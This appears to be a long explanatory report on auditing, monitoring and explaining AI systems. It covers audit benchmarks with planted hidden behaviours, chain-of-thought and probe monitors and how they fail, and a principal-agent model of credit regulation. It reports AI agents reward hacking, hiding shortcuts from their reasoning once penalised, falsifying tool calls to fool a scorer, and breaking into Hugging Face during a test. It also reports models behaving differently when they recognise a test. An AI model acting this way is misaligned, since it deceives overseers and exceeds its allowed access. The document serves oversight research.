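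The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

Three of the tools change how the agent prompts the target. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes what the *user* might say next. In text completion, the target continues plain text outside the usual chat format. Each tool also has a version in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results.

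| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the model's internals. Tools that did raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

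Internal evidence helped the agent in one case, but another method worked better. Some of the models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone on one of these models, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government and so prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Prefilling with a helper model succeeded in 15 runs.

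The models' training affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that tested text completion only on the easiest group could report an 87% success rate and have little idea how the tool would perform on other models.

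### Why a good tool may not help an investigator

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Many tools that passed this check didn't help the agent, and the researchers give three reasons why.

The agent often didn't use the tool it was given. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it had that tool without a helper. When it had prefilling, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

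Tools also distracted the agents. Petri's scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read summaries of its transcripts questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tool. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the target was trying to preserve itself. Steering the target towards honesty was worse, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

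Finally, the agent sometimes had the evidence it needed but drew the wrong conclusion. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong clue by pointing to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another target's replies became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation continued. The transcripts showed this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

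A stronger agent or a person might make fewer of these mistakes. Even so, an auditor should ask the supplier of an explanation tool how often investigators reached the right conclusion with the tool, compared with investigators who had only ordinary chat. The scoring should also be stricter than AuditBench's, which counts ten guesses as a success if one is correct. A real auditor has no answer key and would still have to find out which of the ten is true.

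### What planted faults can show

A tester can measure how often an auditor finds a fault that is present if the tester planted the fault, but almost never if it arose naturally. The bank could cheaply train copies of its credit model with ten invented quirks, such as a penalty for one branch's address format, and give the copies to validators who don't know what the quirks are.

The result also gives a rough estimate of what the validators have missed in the real model:

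total natural faults ≈ natural faults found / share of planted faults found

If the validators find eight of the ten planted quirks and four natural faults, the estimate is 4 / 0.8 = 5 natural faults in total, so about one is still hidden. But this assumes that natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If they are half as likely to be found, the validators find only 40% of them, so the estimate becomes 4 / 0.4 = 10 and about six are still hidden.

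Natural faults in language models are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. The AuditBench models learned their flaws through a short, narrow round of extra training. Research cited by Sheshadri and colleagues found that this kind of training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may leave no such trace. Researchers can also plant only the faults they have thought of, so planted faults are a poor sample of the faults nobody has thought of.

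Failure on planted faults is more informative than success, because a tool that can't find a narrow, deliberately planted flaw probably won't find a subtle one that arose by accident. Success shows only that the tool is worth testing on harder cases.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use evidence from inside the model in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and the tests they ran. One use of this evidence is to check whether the model recognised that it was being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may behave differently with real users, and its output may not show that it recognised the test.

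Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports such a check. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

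No reader could have obtained this useful information from the model's replies. It lowers the value of the audit it accompanies, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audit may still be a good guide if the model merely remarked on an unrealistic detail in some of the 43%, but it may be badly misleading if the model declined to do something harmful because it recognised a test.

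To measure how much a model's behavior changes when it treats an audit as a test, developers could steer the model so that it no longer does, then repeat the audit, using random steering as a comparison. They should also report how well the investigator and judge performed on transcripts with known correct scores, because AuditBench's agents often had the right internal evidence but misread it.

Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. A percentage in a system card can easily give false confidence to readers who don't know its error rate.

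### When a search finds nothing

The auditor's report will often be that the search found no serious fault. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find a fault if there was one. If *p* is the chance of a fault before the audit, *d* is the chance that the audit would detect it, and the audit never raises false alarms, the chance of a fault after a clean result is:

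*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot has a hidden flaw. If an audit with a detection rate of 87%, the best figure above, finds nothing, that chance falls to 1.4%. With a detection rate of 22%, the average for the hardest AuditBench models, it falls only to 8%.

Repeating a weak audit helps less than it seems to, because the same tool tends to miss the same faults. If ten audits each had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one would succeed 92% of the time, but repeated runs of one tool aren't independent. With chat alone, the AuditBench agent found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs, but found another, deference to users, in only 17. The bank would do better to spend its money on different methods than on more runs of the same one.

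Finding rare faults requires very large tests. If *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which is 1,000 failures a month for a chatbot that holds a million conversations a month. This estimate applies only to conversations like those in the test.

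A search can also miss faults by leaving out some of the records that contain them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan left out a set of transcripts of runs in which models also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

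Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is much stronger evidence than a clean result from the earlier search would have been, because this search was far broader and the known incidents tested it in the same way planted faults would.

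### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, is unlikely. Much of the argument depends on the absence of signs of severe misalignment. That absence is reassuring if models lack strong "covert capabilities", or the ability to undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them, because severe misalignment would then probably have left signs. One of the report's main claims is that models are unlikely to have such capabilities, and much of the rest of the argument is weaker if that claim is false. Anthropic lists this dependence among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

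METR assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and to a lesser extent because of Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

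The reason for a conclusion about a model matters more than the conclusion itself. A conclusion based on good evidence about the model's aims might carry over to a more capable successor trained in a similar way, but one based on limited ability stops holding as ability grows, and AI systems are improving quickly. Developers most need internal evidence to support conclusions about aims, and the evidence available in 2026 doesn't yet do that.

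In May, METR had reached a similar verdict on a different risk when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", an error that an outsider could catch only by seeing the staff's answers.

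### The access auditors need

The blind audits suggest that auditors who can only send messages to a model will miss some hidden flaws. But more access isn't always worth its cost to security and trade secrets. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, recommends matching access to the scope of the audit and the behaviour in question. Applied to the bank, this might look as follows:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What it allows |
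|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to choose inputs and see outputs | Changing the branch in an applicant's file and rescoring it |
| White-box | Parameters, source code and training procedure | Using probes or steering, or testing whether further training removes a chatbot's safeguards |
| Outside-the-box | Training data and other facts about the wider system | Tracing a quirk to the branch whose records caused it |

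Any audit of a model requires at least black-box access. For the credit model, that may be enough to test for most suspected faults. An auditor looking for unsuspected faults should also have the training data, because they can get ideas for tests from unusual records. The case for white-box access is stronger for a language model that might conceal something, though AuditBench shows that this access helps little without tools and investigators who can use it.

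The auditor also needs enough independence to report bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It says evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the risk report too early to benefit from this access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

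An auditor with better access may still be unable to share the evidence it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, used high access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, but they know where they are doing so. An audit contract should guarantee the auditor at least these rights, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the auditor omitted a finding or there was none.

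If the bank rents the chatbot's underlying model from another company, it can give its auditor the instructions it wrote, its records of conversations and a copy of the chatbot to test. It can't hand over the model's parameters or training data, because it has never had them. Diakopoulos points out that an audit of the whole system may therefore need access to several organisations. The bank should ask for that access before it signs the contract with the supplier.

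## Detecting failures in use and explaining them afterwards

Some failures appear only once people are using a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic reviewed its Mythos Preview model for 24 hours before staff began using it more widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, while Anthropic was monitoring that use.

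A monitor checks a system's inputs, internal activity or outputs while people use it. Unlike an auditor, it may have to check every conversation before the user gets a reply, so it has to be fast and use little compute. It also has to raise very few false alarms, because nearly all the conversations it checks are harmless.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the bank's chatbot has a million conversations a month and one in 10,000 is harmful, for example because a customer wants help committing fraud. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

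| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 99 | 9,999 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1%. If staff take five minutes to review each alarm, they need about 840 hours a month, and they spend almost all of it on customers who did nothing wrong. In general, where *r* is the share of cases that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

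share of alarms that are real = *rd* / [*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*]

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one real alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so half of all alarms would be real. A bank buying a monitor should therefore ask how often it flags ordinary customers, because "99% accurate" is nearly meaningless without that number.

A second, slower check on the flagged conversations can also help. If it has the same error rates as the first, it passes on 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both flag customers who ask how a scam works so they can avoid it, many more false alarms will get through.

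### Probes on a model's internal activity

Of the ways to monitor what happens inside a language model, probes take the least compute, because they use activations the model already computes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in publicly available versions of Gemini.

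A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The simplest probe multiplies the activation *x* for each token by a list of learned weights *w* and averages the results over all *n* tokens:

score = (*w* · *x*₁ + *w* · *x*₂ + … + *w* · *xₙ*) / *n*

If the score is above a threshold, the system can block the request or send it for further checks.

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails when a harmful request is a small part of a long document. Suppose the request takes up 20 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores zero. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 2, but in a prompt of 100,000 tokens it is 0.002. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for most of their experiments calculates a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest, which would be 10 in both prompts. However, a longer prompt has more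 chances of scoring high by accident. One version that picked out the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

The table compares the simplest probe and the chosen one with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given written instructions to look for attacks.

| Error | Simplest probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
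| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as part of a story missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

When setting the threshold, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are so rare. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% means about 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. They recommend using the probe for clear cases and a language model for doubtful ones. Using Flash on 8% of prompts produced a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The combination could also outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

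The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor, so a bank that can look inside its model has little reason not to try one. But Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also tested their probes only on what users asked for, so the results don't show whether a probe would detect misbehaviour by the chatbot itself.

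### Plain probes and sparse autoencoders

A reviewer could judge an alarm more easily if it came with the concepts that set it off. Sparse autoencoders seemed a promising way to identify those concepts, and researchers hoped that a probe built from a few meaningful directions would also work better on unfamiliar inputs. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training probes to detect requests with harmful intent on some jailbreaks and evaluating them on others.

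Plain probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single autoencoder direction couldn't fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 directions could, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probe on new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. A plain probe also did worse on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt, which suggests that the autoencoder was losing information that the probe used.

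The autoencoder did help the researchers notice that their harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They corrected this before the comparison, so the autoencoder may have contributed to the plain probe's success. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods found such patterns about as well.

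The near-perfect result also depended on the test. The simplest probe in the table above is another plain probe, but it missed almost every attack when the prompt was very long. A bank should test a monitor on prompts as long and varied as those its customers send.

### Changes in feature attributions

The bank finds out slowly whether the credit model's scores were right, because a borrower may default two years after getting the loan. The bank can compute SHAP values on the day of the decision, so it can watch for changes in what drives the scores long before it can measure a fall in accuracy.

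To do this, the bank averages the size of each feature's SHAP values over a month's applicants and compares the results with those from a reference month. One common measure is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions:

similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²)

Here are some invented figures:

| Feature | Share in reference month | Share this month |
|---|---|---|
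| Income | 40% | 25% |
| Existing debt | 30% | 30% |
| Length of employment | 20% | 35% |
| Everything else | 10% | 10% |

The similarity is 0.92. To judge whether that should raise an alarm, the bank first needs to measure how much the figure normally varies from month to month. If the model and the SHAP baseline are the same as before, the shift must come from the applicants or from how the bank records their details. For example, there could be a recession, or a new form could record employment in months instead of years, and an analyst has to open some files to find out which.

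Tracking the inputs directly is simpler and would also reveal the new form. But attributions give little weight to changes in inputs the model hardly uses, so tracking attributions should lead to fewer pointless alarms.

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) applies a related idea to a bank's fraud model that checked 50,000 transactions a day. Each explanation gets a quality score based on how fully the main features account for the prediction (50%), agreement between SHAP and LIME (30%), and consistency with earlier explanations of similar decisions (20%). The bank tracks the share of decisions whose explanations score too low. The model was 98.46% accurate, but when auditors arrived, this share was 23% overall and 62% for transactions above $10,000, the riskiest category.

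The breakdown by category is worth copying. The quality score is less convincing, because agreement between SHAP and LIME is weak evidence that either is right. Pathak also reports that a straight-line trend predicted the problem six months ahead. But that line rises by 0.8 percentage points a week and reaches 25% in week 50, so it would have been below zero for the first 18 weeks. This is one author's account of one system, and the forecast needs much better evidence.

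### Reading the chain of thought

A reviewer can't tell from a probe's score what a model was trying to do. To find out, a developer can have a second language model read the first one's chain of thought. The second model receives the task, the reasoning, the actions and instructions on what to look for, and returns a suspicion score, perhaps from 0 to 10. A person reviews any case that scores above a threshold.

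Kramár and colleagues point out that using a model as capable as the one being monitored to check every interaction could double the cost. But the monitored model's reasoning may reveal a plan before the model carries it out, and a reviewer can read the passage that caused the alarm.

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought works only if the reasoning mentions the misbehaviour, and reasoning that helps people predict the model's answers may still leave this out. METR (2025) describes Google DeepMind research which found that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. A monitor should therefore be more reliable when an agent has to plan a long and difficult fraud than when a chatbot slants a short answer, which it can do without written reasoning.

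Even this may not hold for newer models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its chain of thought than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at release because the benchmark that measures it didn't yet exist. A model with more control can more easily keep something out of its written reasoning. Some models may also write down less of their important reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. Developers should retest a reasoning monitor for each new model by planting misbehaviour and counting how often the monitor finds it.

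### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how training can undermine this kind of monitor. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In one training run, Google used a penalty to discourage such shortcuts and accidentally applied it to the model's written reasoning as well. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

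The shortcuts themselves probably became more common. In a passage that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), features of the model's solutions associated with hacking increased by 26% during the run. Suppose this means that the model went from 100 shortcuts to 126. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every mention would have reported a 10% improvement, and one that counted hacking-related words would have reported a 61% improvement, while the problem got 26% worse. (The percentages come from different measures, so the calculation is only a rough guide.)

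The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, and there the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model's silence about its shortcuts in the first run.

A regulator could easily cause the same damage by requiring that a model's reasoning contain no plans to break the law. This would encourage developers to train the plans out of the text, and the model might still carry them out. It would be better to require developers not to reward or penalise a model's reasoning in training. Because Google's problem was an accident, developers should also check that the system that grades the model can't see the reasoning, and disclose any training run in which it could.

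Developers can still act on what a monitor finds. If the reasoning shows that a model is exploiting a faulty test, they can repair the test. But they shouldn't train the model until the monitor stops flagging problems. Developers who don't want customers to read raw reasoning can show them a summary instead of training the reasoning to look presentable.

### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much investigators can establish when they have unusually good records. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages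 and files from a message board that the agents were using without permission.

The investigators established from these records that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They also reconstructed the order of events, and their transcripts supported Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off.

The agents' motives were harder to determine. Many agents had been trying to complete tasks that a flaw in the test had made impossible, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many were already confident that their tasks had no solution, so the answers would have helped them little. Their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the other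 agents.

METR writes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by this, and that caution seems about right. The agents' reasoning, messages and actions all support this explanation, which makes the conclusion much stronger than it would be on the reasoning alone. But the investigators couldn't run the main model involved, so they couldn't test their explanation by changing the circumstances. The evidence about motive would have been far better if they had told fresh copies of the agents exactly how the test was scored and those copies had then left Hugging Face alone.

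Each type of record has its own weakness:

| Record | What it helped establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Who coordinated with whom, and when | The board wasn't the agents' only means of communication |
| Tool calls | Which commands the agents ran | Agents had falsified some of them |
| Reasoning | What the agents believed and intended | It may leave out the real cause, and the beliefs may be false |

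The falsified tool calls are the most serious problem for future investigators. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But METR's search missed some falsifications the investigators already knew about, and they can't rule out more sophisticated ones.

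The agents didn't seem to try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read it. METR isn't sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents had never learned to hide theirs. If so, the agents' motives were readable here because OpenAI followed the rule against such training, which Google broke by accident.

The conclusions also depended on how the investigators searched. They had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost about $400,000 in computing credits. One search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. Missing data also caused mistakes. For example, the investigators first thought that a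 name that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent.

None of this explains why the models tended to behave this way. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to cover both, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, so it also sees value in narrower investigations that establish the basic facts quickly.

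### Who has the records

OpenAI ran the agents on its own systems and could give investigators almost everything. If the bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that they can skip a loan payment, the bank owes the customer an explanation, but it is in a much weaker position to give one because it rents the model from another company. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that the service returns only the final output by default, though customers such as the bank can also ask for summaries of the reasoning. An investigator can't treat these summaries as the model's own words. Google Cloud also warns that a model may respond without any reasoning even when the customer has turned it on, which leaves none to record.

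The supplier may have fuller records, but it has no duty to the bank's customer and may delete them before anyone complains. It may also have withdrawn the model, in which case nobody can rerun the conversation. When audit trails are inadequate, often nobody can trace harm to a responsible party. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists both problems among the ways that AI agents fail.

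The bank can avoid much of this by deciding what to keep before it launches the chatbot. For each conversation, it should record:

- everything the model received, including the bank's instructions, earlier messages and any documents the system looked up
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the full output, and every tool call with its result
- any reasoning or summary the supplier provides, with a note of which it is, or that there was none
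- the monitor's score and threshold, and what staff did about any alarm

If the chatbot can take actions, such as changing a payment date, the payment system should keep its own record of each action, which the chatbot must not be able to alter. An investigator can then compare that record with the tool calls in the transcript. The bank's contract with the supplier should also state how long the supplier keeps its records, who may see them after an incident and how much notice the supplier gives before withdrawing a model.

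The credit model needs fewer records. The bank should keep each applicant's data exactly as the model received it, the version of the model, the score and the reasons it gave. It also needs to keep the reference group it used for SHAP, since the reasons depend on that group.

These logs contain a lot of personal information, which is a good reason to restrict access and set a date for deletion. That date should fall after the customer's deadline for challenging the decision.

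The bank can test its logs before an incident. For the credit model, staff take 100 old applications from the logs and score them again, and every score should match the original exactly. For the chatbot, people who weren't involved take 20 old conversations and try to work out what the model received, what it did and whether anyone responded to an alarm. If they can't, they won't be able to do it after an incident either.

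## Aligning the incentives of developers, deployers and the people judged

A bank could keep perfect records of a credit model that serves only the bank. The bank may profit from a score that understates risk, while its regulator wants scores that stay accurate in a recession or that treat racial groups more equally. The regulator can't study everything a complex model does, so it has to judge the model from a summary. That summary helps align the incentives of the bank and the regulator only if it covers what they disagree about.

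### What a summary leaves to the lender

Blattner and colleagues treat this as a game between a principal, who delegates a decision, and an agent, who makes it. Here the regulator is the principal and the lender is the agent:

1. The regulator decides which kinds of model to allow, what the explanation must cover and which explanations it will accept.
2. The lender learns from its data how borrowers behave.
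3. The lender builds the model it likes best among those whose explanations the regulator will accept.

The explanation is a short formula that imitates the model's scores as closely as it can. If *f*(*x*) is the score of an applicant with the facts *x*, the explanation consists of the weights *b* that minimise the average of:

[*f*(*x*) − (*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *bₖxₖ*)]²

The formula might cover five facts out of 500. The regulator can require particular weights but can't see what else the model does. Blattner and colleagues prove that a lender who wants accurate predictions will follow the regulator's wishes on the part of the score the formula covers and its own on the rest.

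In a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented numbers, a credit score depends on whether applicants have defaulted before and whether they have a home-equity line, which is credit secured on a house. The lender and the regulator agree that a past default should lower the score by 20 points. Over good and bad years together, people with home-equity lines repay slightly more often than others, so the lender wants to give them 5 extra points. In a recession they repay less often, and the regulator worries about recessions, so it wants to deduct 10 points. An explanation that covers only past defaults would show the regulator the 20-point deduction it wanted, but not the lender's bonus for home-equity lines.

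### Three policies compared

The regulator could allow only models simple enough to disclose in full, which in this example means a score based on one fact. Or it could allow any model and ask for an explanation. A general-purpose explanation would cover whatever accounts for most of the variation in scores, while a targeted one would cover whatever the two parties disagree about.

Suppose that 30% of applicants have a home-equity line, that having one is unrelated to past defaults, and that the average score is right under every policy. If the model's treatment of home-equity lines differs by *d* points from what the regulator wants, the average squared error from the regulator's point of view is *d*² × 0.3 × 0.7.

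| Policy | Points for a home-equity line | Distance from the regulator's wish | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model using past defaults only | 0 | 10 | 21 |
| Any model, with a general explanation covering past defaults | +5 | 15 | 47 |
| Any model, with a targeted explanation covering home-equity lines | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The simple model works better than the general explanation here because ignoring home-equity lines does less harm than letting the lender reward them. If the lender had wanted to deduct 5 points instead, the distance under the general explanation would be 5 and the error only about 5, so the regulator would do better to allow the complex model.

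Blattner and colleagues prove that a complex model with an explanation serves the regulator better than a simple model if the part of the disagreement that the explanation misses is smaller than the part of the regulator's ideal score that the simple model misses. Simple models are therefore best when the conflict is severe, or too complex for a short explanation to capture, and the ideal score is fairly simple. A general explanation works well when the parties disagree about the main drivers of the score. In theory, a targeted explanation is never worse than a general one of the same length, but the regulator has to know what the conflict is to target it.

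Some apparent conflicts disappear when the model is flexible enough. If a lender and a regulator care about different groups of borrowers but agree on how likely each borrower is to repay, a flexible model can fit both groups, given enough data. A simple model can't fit both, so somebody has to decide which group gets the worse predictions.

When the conflict is about discrimination, a targeted explanation should include the facts that best predict which group a person belongs to, even if they are weak predictors of repayment.

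### The lending study

To test the theory, Blattner and colleagues used the files of about 300,000 Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained models on 80% of the files, using 518 facts about each borrower, and tested them on the rest. The models predicted each borrower's chance of repaying over the next two years, and the simulated lender approved anyone whose chance was at least 85%. The explanations covered five facts.

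The regulator in the main case wanted smaller differences between racial groups. The models didn't receive borrowers' race. The researchers estimated it from names and addresses to measure these differences.

| Policy | Approval gap (points) | Average score gap (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Five-fact model chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
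| Five-fact model chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general explanation | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted explanation | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

Without restrictions, the lender approved white applicants about 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. A general explanation cut this gap to 0.9 points and a targeted one almost eliminated it, with more accurate predictions than either simple model. The general explanation focused on past trouble with debt. The targeted one included facts about access to credit, such as a person's average card limit, which predict minority status better than past debt trouble does.

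The near-zero result applies only to approvals at the 85% cut-off. Minority applicants still scored 4 points lower on average, and the gap was slightly smaller under the regulator's own five-fact model. A lender that also uses scores to set interest rates could pass the test on approvals and still charge minority customers more.

The simple models were also weak baselines. A linear model using all the facts had an error of 0.0959, close to the unrestricted complex model's 0.0934. Nobody can take in the linear model's 518 weights at once, but Rudin argues for carefully built readable models, and the study didn't include one with, say, 40 terms.

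In the other case, the regulator cared only about predictions in a bad economy, while the lender gave the bad economy a weight of 20%. The researchers had no recession in their data, so they simulated one by assuming that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card would all default in a bad economy and that none would in a good one. The last column below combines the two errors using the lender's weights.

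| Policy | Error in a good economy | Error in a bad economy | Lender's overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.110 |
| Five-fact model chosen by the lender | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.123 |
| Five-fact model chosen by the regulator | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.142 |
| Complex model, general explanation | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 0.130 |
| Complex model, targeted explanation | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.131 |

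Both explanations gave the regulator better predictions for a bad economy than any simple model did. Targeting added little, because the facts that predict default in general also help predict who is vulnerable in a recession. Blattner and colleagues conclude that complex models with explanations leave both the lender and the regulator better off. The lender is better off only compared with using the simple model the regulator would choose, since the lender's own simple model has a lower overall error (0.123, against 0.131). The effect on lending was also small. In the bad economy, the unrestricted lender approved 64.8% of the people who went on to default, and the lender with the targeted explanation approved 63.5%.

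The main practical difficulty for the regulator is knowing which weights to demand. In the study, the researchers calculated them by building the regulator's ideal complex model from the same data. A real supervisor would need comparable data and a team able to build a rival model. That is expensive, but a supervisor of large banks could reasonably afford it and could use the same model to examine many lenders.

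### True explanations that suit the lender
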